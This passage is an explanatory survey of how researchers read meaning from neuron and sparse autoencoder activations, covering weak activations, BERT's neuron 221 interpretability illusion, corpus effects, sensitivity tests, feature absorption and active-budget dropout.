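Weaker examples can also reveal something that the strongest ones don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. They set up the training images so that the squares in them tended to be on the left, the ovals in the middle and the hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, about 60% of the images followed this pattern.

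The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then chose six random images from around the point where the score changes from positive to negative. Three were non-square shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Being on the left had apparently made up for not being a square, while some squares elsewhere had received low scores. A plausible explanation is that a large, clear square gets a very high score wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference only in doubtful cases.

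Six images are a very small sample, and the researchers knew what bias to look for because they had created it. But they had other evidence that the network used position. Its internal states just before the output were somewhat more alike for images with shapes in similar positions, and the researchers didn't see this pattern after training without the bias. The bias was mild enough not to reduce accuracy on a test set with no link between shape and position, so that test wouldn't have revealed it.

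The unit in this experiment was a network output trained to match the label "square". Hidden features have no such label, and the features of a sparse autoencoder can't go below zero, so the test doesn't transfer exactly. The general problem probably still applies, because people can only notice a side influence if they see cases where the main influence doesn't overwhelm it. O'Mahony and colleagues also retrained classifiers using mid-range examples from two collections of photographs, and report that this reduced the classifiers' reliance on misleading cues.

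### How much weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues looked beyond the top examples of their four features. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations on how well the text matched the feature's description (a later section discusses such ratings). Texts with strong activations all matched well, but the match got worse as activations got weaker.

The weaker examples weren't random, though. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature, which fires strongly on trains, tunnels and ferries, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These results are a best case, because the researchers chose the four features because they were easy to interpret. They also rated random features the same way and found them significantly more specific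 than random neurons, but this is again a comparison and doesn't show how specific the features are in absolute terms.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why features become less specific at low activations, and these have different implications for the label:

- The model may use a weaker activation to express less confidence that the concept is present. The label can then stay as it is.
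- The feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ones. "Golden Gate Bridge" would then be too narrow, and something like "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge" would be closer.
- The description may be slightly wrong in a way that is easier to see in weaker examples.
- The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or other features whose directions overlap with this one may be interfering. In that case the weak firings could be mostly noise.

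They give two reasons for not worrying much about the weakest activations. One is that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's copy of the internal state much worse. If the copy barely changes, those activations can't have contributed much to it. This is a good argument, but it covers only activations small enough to pass that test, so it doesn't justify ignoring everything outside the top 20.

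Their other reason is that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is reasonable for a single token, since the decoder adds a feature's direction in proportion to its activation. But weak activations can be so much more common that they contribute more in total. In the thought experiment, if every activation sits at the midpoint of its interval, the 300 bridge tokens provide only 13% of the summed activation. Training measures errors in the copy by squared distance, so we could instead square each activation before summing, which is more favourable to the defence. The bridge tokens still provide only about 32% of that total, and the mixed text provides the rest.

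If the same 9,700 tokens instead all had activations below 1, the bridge would account for more than 80% of the squared total, and it would be fair to call the feature a bridge feature with some noise. The top examples would look the same in both cases, but the activation histogram on a feature page would show the difference.

None of these sums measures the effect on the model's output. A small activation might have no effect on later layers, or it might change the output when two outputs are almost equally likely. Templeton and colleagues changed features by hand and observed the results, but in their examples for the bridge and transit features, they set the activations to 10 and 5 times their normal maximums, respectively. Those experiments are informative about very strong activations but don't show what weak ones do.

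### Cammarata's estimate for neurons

A recent dispute about neurons centers on how to count weak activations. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are "not yet understood". A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range, and the two sides may respond to different things. He says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

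These estimates are far more optimistic than earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

He describes the new figures as preliminary and explains in a footnote how much they depend on his choices. "How far to go into weak activations is a big factor here," he writes. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. He thinks including weaker activations usually adds related subjects and seldom makes a clear neuron look like an arbitrary mixture. For strong activations in the sets he has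 studied more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small.

"One main job" is therefore a looser standard than specificity. The Titanic neuron can have one job by Cammarata's count even if most of its firings have nothing to do with the Titanic. Someone who labelled it "Titanic" after reading the top examples would identify its theme but mispredict many of its activations. So even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't mean that 90% of such labels are accurate over the whole range of activations.

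Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common than fractions of the strongest activation because they are easier to think about, but he is "somewhat against trying to standardize things across all neurons" and prefers to trust each neuron's natural range. This is reasonable for someone studying a single neuron, since the boundary between meaningful and negligible activations may differ between neurons. But it makes an overall percentage harder to check, because another researcher needs to know where he drew the boundary each time.

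Cammarata's best argument for the optimistic view is that readers have given up too early. The standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, in a 2014 image model called InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases are valuable because almost any two objects have something in common, so a theme proposed after seeing the examples needs a test it could fail. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

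Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Cammarata found that apparently unrelated firings of the Titanic neuron often came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only the earlier text to judge the context. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Once decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words. In cases like these, a reader would misunderstand the neuron by either dismissing the odd examples as noise or taking them as proof of a second meaning.

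Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports another concern, that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

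Thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, tools and standards. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Changing what counts as one meaning could shift the estimate much more, and that standard has changed since 2023, along with the tools.

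Some of the disagreement may be about how finely to divide meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activations into small pieces of meaning, group them, and revise a description of each group using the neuron's actual activations. They report that this uncovers hidden polysemanticity, and that the descriptions match activations significantly better than descriptions produced in one step. Cammarata could accept that result and still say that many of the groups derive from one main function. But the separate descriptions appear to be more useful than a single theme for predicting when a neuron will fire.

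Cammarata plans to publish a companion paper with more detail on the larger models. If it gives the share of single-job neurons at several activation thresholds, readers can see how quickly the 90% figure falls as the threshold drops.

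## When the pattern depends on the text that was searched

A page that samples strong and weak activations fairly still covers only the text that was searched. Premise 2 is that the pattern on the page would also hold in other text. The best-known evidence against it concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched three bodies of text for the sentences that most strongly activate one BERT neuron, and each search suggested a different meaning.

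### Neuron 221

The neuron is number 221 in BERT's last layer. The researchers used the same model for every search and changed only the text. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron's top sentences ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences begin with an exact date and report an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium or a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, the top sentences describe a character taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

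They call this an "interpretability illusion", and ran a larger study to see how common it is. The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and the researchers represented each sentence by the final internal state at that marker, which has one number for each of 768 neurons. For comparison, they drew random directions, each a random list of 768 weights, and ranked sentences by the weighted sum of their 768 numbers.

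Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Each set came from a single corpus and contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Any property of topic, wording or form could count as a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
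|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

Top sentences clearly have more in common than random sentences, but this was as true for random directions as for neurons, and BERT's training gave those particular directions no specific role. A pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit is dedicated to that pattern. A later section covers other comparisons like this.

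The corpus affected both whether people saw a pattern and which pattern they saw. Both annotators found a pattern in only 5 of 12 sets of top sentences from the novels, compared with 42 of 46 sets from the other three corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would ideally have 1. The average somewhat overstates the changes between corpora because one set could contain two patterns.

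These samples are small. With 25 sets, the true share of neuron sets that show a pattern could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. The paper describes the sets as 25 neurons, but its counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets. Showing 25 neurons in all four corpora would have taken 100 sets, so the average of 2.5 must come from a less complete comparison.

The annotators also knew which corpus they were reading. This may have led them to describe similar things in different terms, such as "historical events" in Wikipedia and "plans" in a novel, which would raise the count of distinct patterns. Such a bias can't easily explain the large gap between top and random sentences, which came from the same corpora. The case of neuron 221 doesn't depend on the annotators, since questions about songs are clearly different from reports of dated events.

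### How one direction can produce several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The corpora occupy separate regions in the space of internal states, sentences close together in that space resemble each other, and people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The first two are easier to picture if each sentence has two numbers, x and y, instead of 768. This invented example has six groups of sentences. The neuron's activation is x, and each group's value along the arbitrary direction is −0.6x + 0.8y.

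| Group | Corpus | x | y | Neuron | Arbitrary direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Quora | 5 | 1 | 5 | −2.2 |
| Programming | Quora | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Relationship advice | Quora | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Chemistry | Wikipedia | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Village populations | Wikipedia | 1 | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |

The neuron activates most on Quora sentences about songs and Wikipedia sentences about dated events. Both groups have an activation of 5 although they are 8 units apart, because the neuron ignores y. The songs are much closer to the programming questions, about 2.2 units away. Someone who searched only Quora would call this a song neuron, but songs just happen to be the group at the edge of the Quora region where the activation is highest.

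The arbitrary direction gives equally tidy results: relationship advice when the text comes from Quora, and village populations when it comes from Wikipedia. Every direction has some sentences at its far end, and if similar sentences lie close together, those sentences will usually seem to share a theme.

A linear classifier that used only BERT's internal state could identify with high accuracy which of the four real corpora a sentence came from. This is good evidence that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's representation space.

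The evidence on neighbours is weaker. The researchers compared a top sentence's distances to the other top sentences with its distances to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten are a clump of neighbours, these two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but it wasn't significant at the 5% level within either Wikipedia corpus alone. The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from such clumps, which seems too strong given how small the overlaps are.

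A few unusual sentences also appeared disproportionately often among the top examples. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest took up 48% of all the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the next most frequent was about songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher. So neuron 221's apparent interest in songs may largely reflect which questions are unusual on Quora. Unusual questions don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it remained after the researchers removed the farthest 1% and then the farthest 10%.

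The random sets show the third cause, annotator error. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The annotators also had very different standards, and the number of patterns they found ranged from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept can be present in the space of internal states. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region where one corpus lies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

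In the table above, songs are a local concept. No songs appear among the Quora questions as x increases from 1 to 3, and they appear at x = 5 only because their cluster is there. If the word "weird" became steadily more common as x increased among the Quora questions but not among the Wikipedia passages, it would indicate a dataset-level concept. If it became more common in both, it would indicate a global one.

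The researchers looked for these trends using 915 words that were reasonably common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they divided each corpus into five groups by activation, ordered the groups from lowest to highest, and checked whether a word's frequency always rose or always fell from one group to the next. If the groups were in random order, a word would pass this test 1.7% of the time. Within single corpora, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four.

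Most of the trends were therefore tied to particular corpora. If trends in the four corpora were independent, multiplying their separate rates would give about 0.5%. The observed 1.9% is nearly four times that, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. The words with the most trends across all four corpora were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which a person reading ten sentences would hardly notice.

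The neuron 221 result shows that a neuron's meaning can't be inferred from a pattern in one corpus, but it doesn't show that the neuron has no meaning. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten sentences may share an eye-catching concept other than the one the neuron encodes. Neuron 221 may have a meaning that none of the three searches revealed, or it may be polysemantic and really respond to all three patterns.

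### Whether the problem affects sparse autoencoders

This problem should be less common in the features of a sparse autoencoder. Neuron 221 has some value on every sentence, so every corpus has a top ten, even if the neuron has nothing to do with the subject. A sparse feature may not fire at all in a corpus without its concept, and the reader would then see no examples instead of ten misleading ones about songs. An autoencoder is also trained to rebuild each state from a few of its directions, which makes them less arbitrary than random directions and perhaps less arbitrary than single neurons.

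If the searched text contains no strong examples of a feature, its page may still show weak activations on unrelated text. A reader can guard against this by comparing the feature's strongest activation in one corpus with its strongest in another. Examples from novels with a maximum activation of 2 are not very informative if the same feature reaches 40 in computer code.

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues published *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the closest test of the same features on different corpora. They studied sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using samples from the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each corpus, they had a language model write a new description of each feature.

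For Pythia-160M, 258 features had at least one activating example in the Pile sample but only 215 had one in the Wikipedia sample, so at least 43 features activated in the first but not in the second. Each sample contained only 320,000 tokens, about a tenth of the text used for the Neuronpedia page for feature 79158, so some of the missing features might well have activated in a larger sample of Wikipedia.

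How well the descriptions predicted activations depended heavily on the corpus, which a later section covers. Their wording changed less, and two automatic measures of similarity rated them as alike even when their scores varied a lot. If the descriptions kept the same meaning, then the apparent meaning of these features depended much less on the corpus than that of neuron 221. However, an automatic measure might rate two short descriptions as similar because they share a style and length. Stronger evidence would come from people reading pairs of descriptions from different corpora and judging whether they name the same concept.

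A related problem arises when researchers search for a feature instead of reading its page. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features in Google's Gemma 2 that track whether a question is answerable. Some features did this well across several datasets, but the standard search method failed to find them. The paper suggests that the autoencoders' training objective may be partly responsible, along with a tendency to split complex concepts among several features. A browser user's best match on one dataset may therefore not be the feature that works most widely.

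### How much a broad corpus helps

One reply is that the BERT researchers searched narrow corpora one at a time, whereas many browsers use a broad mixture. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument about their own study of GPT-2 and Pythia in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They took prompts from the Pile, which combines datasets of code, books, academic writing and other text, and counted how many of these datasets contributed to each of 50 sets of top prompts. Every set mixed at least two, and 46 mixed three or more. A pattern that holds across code, books and academic papers is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them.

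Their second argument is that each neuron they chose has output weights that closely match one token, such as "only", so its effect on the output gives some idea of its meaning whatever text they search. This is a good reason to trust their interpretations of these neurons, but it doesn't help with units whose effects on the output are hard to interpret.

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text, because all of its top prompts might then come from a single part of the Pile. The BERT study suggests that this could happen often. The researchers compared each neuron's ten highest activations in one corpus with its ten highest in another. In 62% of cases, all ten from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so a search of the two corpora combined would return a top ten from only one of them.

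The arbitrary direction in the invented example behaves this way. Every Wikipedia group has a higher value than every Quora group, so a search of both sources together finds village populations and never shows relationship advice. Combining the sources hides the second pattern from the reader without changing the direction, though the pattern with the strongest response may be the better answer. Listing the top examples from each part of the corpus separately would show both patterns.

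Rare concepts are harder to identify. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Input to Output* that Neuronpedia's pages for a set of Gemma 2 2B autoencoders draw their examples from about 4.7 million tokens of the Pile. A concept that occurs once per million tokens could supply only about five of the 20 examples on a page, so a reader looking for the most common theme could easily choose the wrong one.

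Liu and colleagues found a case where examples from a broad corpus were misleading. Feature 1830 at layer 18 had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, mostly showing the English word "the". The researchers then gave the model each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in its vocabulary on its own. The feature fired on 22 of them, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. They included "InThe", with an activation of 40.25, and the Italian words "nei", "nella" and "nel", which mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew fitted the same pattern. An English "the" that follows "in" would fit it too, so the Neuronpedia examples may have been correct but too uniform to reveal what the feature tracks.

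Searching the vocabulary can also miss what a feature responds to. Another feature at the same layer didn't fire on any single token, but it fired on 39 tokens when "Despite" came before them, most strongly on "soundness" and "flawless". Testing only isolated tokens would have made the feature seem dead.

The Pile was still a reasonable place to start in general. The researchers had an AI agent write and revise descriptions of 100 features, starting from either Neuronpedia's examples or the vocabulary search. They scored each description on new texts, some that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't. The final scores averaged 91.4% with Neuronpedia's examples and 88.5% with the vocabulary search. A broad corpus therefore seems to work well for most features, though the pages for a minority don't show what the feature means.

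The date of the text also matters. The Pile came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it must contain very few conversations between people and modern AI assistants. If a Gemma feature responds mainly to an assistant declining a request, the examples on its page will probably show something else. Researchers have to search chat transcripts to find out how a feature behaves in chat.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adjusted artificial inputs until they activated each BERT neuron as strongly as possible. The best single word in BERT's vocabulary reached only about 3% of that level on average, which they take as a reason to doubt that words can reveal what a neuron encodes. But the artificial inputs lie well away from the inputs that real words produce, and BERT wouldn't encounter them in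 ordinary use. For someone who wants to know what a unit does with text, leaving other kinds of text out of the search is a more serious gap than leaving out artificial inputs.

### Narrow features and accidents of the corpus

A pattern can disappear when the corpus changes even if the feature's label is correct. A feature for Python errors, for example, should not fire on a collection of novels. Van der Ben and colleagues say that features in their own results that score differently on Wikipedia and the Pile may simply be specific to one domain. However, they found the same inconsistency between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar general text. They think the likely cause there is chance variation in which examples each sample includes.

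Testing a feature on other kinds of text helps show whether it is narrow or only looks narrow because of the corpus. Suppose that every top example in a medical corpus is a drug dose. If the feature doesn't fire on recipes or building plans, "drug doses" may be an accurate label. If it fires just as strongly on "200 g of flour", it probably tracks measured quantities in general, and it looked specific to doses because most measured quantities in the medical corpus were doses. If it fires on flour but much more weakly, the answer is less clear, and the reader has to decide how much weak activations should count.

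Changing the corpus won't separate two properties that occur together in every corpus. For example, drug doses nearly always contain a number, and questions about songs usually put the title in quotation marks. A researcher can instead write test sentences that have one property without the other. For neuron 221, these could be a question about a song, written without quotation marks, and a question containing a quoted phrase unrelated to music.

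## Cases where the feature should fire and does not

A feature page shows only texts on which the feature fired, even if the browser samples weak activations as well as strong ones and the corpus covers every kind of text. Checking premise 3, that the feature fires wherever the pattern occurs, requires looking at the texts that the browser left out because the feature did not fire on them.

A fair sample of firings is enough to estimate a feature's specificity, but estimating its sensitivity requires finding cases of the concept without using the feature, then counting how many make it fire. A reader may notice a few misses by accident, because snippets also show tokens that aren't highlighted. But a passage on which the feature never fires can't appear on the page.

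### A convincing page for a poor detector

Suppose a feature fires on 200 requests out of a million, and 190 of those 200 are harmful. Its specificity is 95%. Its sensitivity depends on how many harmful requests the million contained:

| Harmful requests in the corpus | Caught | Missed | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 190 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 1,900 | 190 | 1,710 | 95% | 10% |
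| 19,000 | 190 | 18,810 | 95% | 1% |

The page could be identical in all three cases, with the same examples, histogram and activation density. In the middle row, a random sample of 20 firings would contain 19 harmful requests on average, and about a third of such samples would contain only harmful requests. If the ten mistakes are among the weaker activations, as often happens, the 20 strongest activations will all be on harmful requests. Anyone would label this feature "harmful requests".

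Suppose a company uses the feature to screen requests. An alarm is well worth acting on, because 19 out of 20 are correct. But the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that a request is harmless, because 0.19% of all requests are harmful and 0.17% of those that raise no alarm are too. The company would let through nine-tenths of the harmful requests, and if it estimated how common they were by counting alarms, its estimate would be too low by a factor of almost ten.

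It also matters which requests the feature misses. If the misses were random, someone who made ten harmful requests would have a 65% chance of triggering at least one alarm. But if the feature fires only on requests about weapons, someone who asks ten times about fraud will never trigger it.

One number on the page does help a little. Rearranging the formula that links the two quantities gives

sensitivity = specificity × activation density / P(C is present)

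Specificity can't be more than 1, so sensitivity can't be more than the feature's density divided by the concept's frequency. Here the density is 0.02% and the concept's frequency is 0.19%, so sensitivity is at most about 10.5%. A reader with an independent estimate of the concept's frequency in the corpus can calculate this limit for any feature, as long as density and frequency are both measured per token or both per passage.

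### Concepts that a simple rule can find

For a few concepts, a program can find the cases without looking inside the model. Bricken and colleagues wrote such programs, which they call proxies, for four features in their small model. Each proxy compares how likely a string s is under the concept with how likely it is in the dataset as a whole:

score(s) = log(P(s given the concept) / P(s))

A score above zero counts as a case of the concept. The Arabic and Hebrew proxies rely on each script having its own blocks of character codes. The DNA proxy treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. The base64 proxy treats base64, a way of writing computer data as text, as a random string of letters, digits and two symbols.

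| Concept | Correlation of feature and proxy | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features fire on some of the Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also counts hexadecimal strings |

A correlation combines specificity and sensitivity. For a rare concept and a feature that is either on or off, it is roughly the square root of their product. The poor detector above would have a correlation of about 0.31. The Arabic feature has a specificity of 81%, so a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of around 68%. This estimate is rough because the published correlation also depends on the strength of each activation, which could raise or lower the figure.

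In a random sample of text, the main Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic feature fired on those instances. When a letter was split into two tokens, the main feature fired on the second token and a third feature fired on the first. The dictionary therefore had features that fired on the Arabic in these places, but someone watching only the main feature would have missed it.

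In all but two of the sampled disagreements over DNA, the feature correctly fired on DNA that the proxy missed, for instance because of the space in "TGG AGT". The feature sometimes does not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, which seems reasonable when "CAT" could still refer to the animal.

Bricken and colleagues put more effort into testing specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. That was sensible for their argument, but it leaves sensitivity less well tested. Their method also works only for concepts that someone can write a rule to detect. They say a simple proxy would be hard to define for text about fantasy games, and "harmful requests" would surely be harder.

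### Writing new texts that ought to activate the feature

Tian and colleagues developed a test that needs neither a rule nor a label. It has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 examples for each feature, ten with the strongest activations and five that include weaker ones. Each example has ten tokens on either side of the token that activated the feature.
2. Show the examples to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts that keep what the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
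3. Run the new texts through the original model and the autoencoder.
4. Report the share of the new texts on which the feature fires.

The instructions left out labels because a feature can fail a test by being unreliable or by having a bad label, and the aim was to measure only unreliability. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. These descriptions were sometimes too general.

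The main analysis covered a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features drawn at random, 2,061 were common enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after cropping. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the usual automatic test of label quality (explained in the next section), 82, or about 6%, missed at least half of the new texts (a sensitivity of 0.5 or less), and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

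Eight features with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues warn that the test may have caused this result for three of the eight, because the generated passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature, which left the model little or no earlier text. Across all the features, failures were more common when those words came early, although most such texts still activated the feature. Each zero is also based on only ten texts. A feature that fires on a quarter of suitable texts would miss ten in a row about 6% of the time, so it is safer to read a zero as "rarely fires on similar text" than as "never fires".

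A low score would mean nothing if the generated texts were bad imitations, so people compared 102 texts with a feature's known examples without knowing each text's source. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated", but rated every text written for another feature "unrelated" or "weakly related". The samples are small but large enough to show that most misses weren't obvious mistakes by the language model.

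Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 dictionaries for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 at a million. Adjusting for how often features fire did not remove the decline, and it appeared in seven autoencoder designs, including one intended to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

These averages probably make the features look better than they are. Features had to fire on their own cropped examples to be included, which removed 51% of those tested at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. The remaining features are likely those that respond to simple, local patterns. Rare features were also excluded.

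Because the new texts resemble the examples, a high score shows only that the feature fires on similar texts. If all 15 examples were requests about weapons, the feature could score 1.0 and still ignore every request about fraud. The label "harmful requests" would then be much too broad, and this test wouldn't reveal the error.

### How a specific feature can take over part of a general one

Some misses result from how autoencoders learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied features that appear to track the first letter of a word. A feature might fire on nearly all words that begin with S but miss one because a more specific feature for that word fires instead. They call this feature absorption. Tian and colleagues describe it as a special case of poor sensitivity and give the example of a "math" feature that fails to fire when a more specific "algebra" feature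 does.

A small calculation shows why training encourages it. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" by a direction s and "the word short" by a direction w, both of length one and at right angles. On the word "short", the internal state is s + w. An autoencoder can copy this state in two ways:

| | S feature | "short" feature | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | fires at 1 along s | fires at 1 along w | 2 |
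| Absorbed | silent | fires at 1.41 along s + w | 1.41 |

Both copies are exact. (The 1.41 is the square root of 2, because the autoencoder scales the direction s + w to length one.) Training penalises the sum of the activations, and the second solution's penalty is about 29% lower. In a design that keeps only the k largest activations, the second solution uses one place instead of two. The combined direction never adds the S part by mistake, because "short" always begins with S.

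The examples on the feature pages would not reveal this. The S feature's page would show "sun", "silver" and "seven", and no exceptions. The other feature's page would show "short", and the feature would be labelled "the word short", although its direction also carries the information about the first letter. The list of similar features might help, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in this idealised case, but a reader would have to suspect a gap before looking there.

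The "sta" feature described earlier, which doesn't fire on "state", fits the same pattern. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" may be another case. Absorption could also help explain why sensitivity declines in larger dictionaries, since they have room for more of these specific features, but the decline alone doesn't prove that absorption contributes to it.

Absorption is worse for a reader than random unreliability in one respect, because the feature consistently misses cases important or frequent enough to have their own feature. In a safety setting, a general "harmful requests" feature might not fire on the type of harm that occurs most often. The remedy is to watch several features together, which requires knowing which ones to watch.

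### Losing a place among the k largest

In designs that keep only the k largest activations, a feature can also fail to fire because k other features have larger activations. This limit of k is called the active budget. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text remained active on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the meaning.

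They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three budgets, so that they could separate the two influences. The figures are for features they class as rare:

| Active budget k | Average sensitivity | Dictionary size | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

The budget made a large difference and the dictionary size made almost none. It may seem odd that more places lead to more dropouts. But the scores near the 128th place are bunched closely together, so a slight change of wording can reorder them. In one case, a sentence said that the band BIGBANG "transcends language", and the paraphrase said that it "surpasses language barriers". One feature went from 128th place, the last that counted, to 155th. (Some features in the last few places have scores of zero or below and weren't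 active to begin with, so examples like this one illustrate the reordering but don't count towards the sensitivity figures.)

Features whose scores were further above the cutoff were more likely to survive the paraphrase. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. The same pattern appeared in a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B that gives each feature its own threshold instead of using a fixed budget. Its dropout rates fell from 62% for features nearest their thresholds to 1.5% for those furthest above. Weak activations can therefore be lost even without a fixed budget, and any sharp cutoff seems likely to have this effect.

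These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that autoencoders with more active features had higher sensitivity. Different measures may explain most of the conflict. Tian and colleagues mainly imitated a feature's strongest examples, which are far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the marginal ones that appear when more features are allowed to be active. If this explanation is right, a reader can be fairly confident that a feature will respond again to text like its top examples, but much less confident about its weaker activations.

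There are reasons to be careful with the sensitivity figures. The test averaged the internal states over all the tokens in a text, whereas the autoencoders had learned mainly from single tokens. In one check, paraphrases of the original text kept the features active 69% of the time, but paraphrases of a completely different text activated them 45% of the time. Much of the apparent reliability may therefore come from features that fire on almost anything in this set-up. Huang and colleagues added a training objective to keep features above the cutoff, but it raised both rates, to 76% and 51% respectively. The "rare" features were active on 0.5 to 5% of the sample, at least eight times the density of feature 79158, the reading feature described earlier.

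### Images that differ in one attribute

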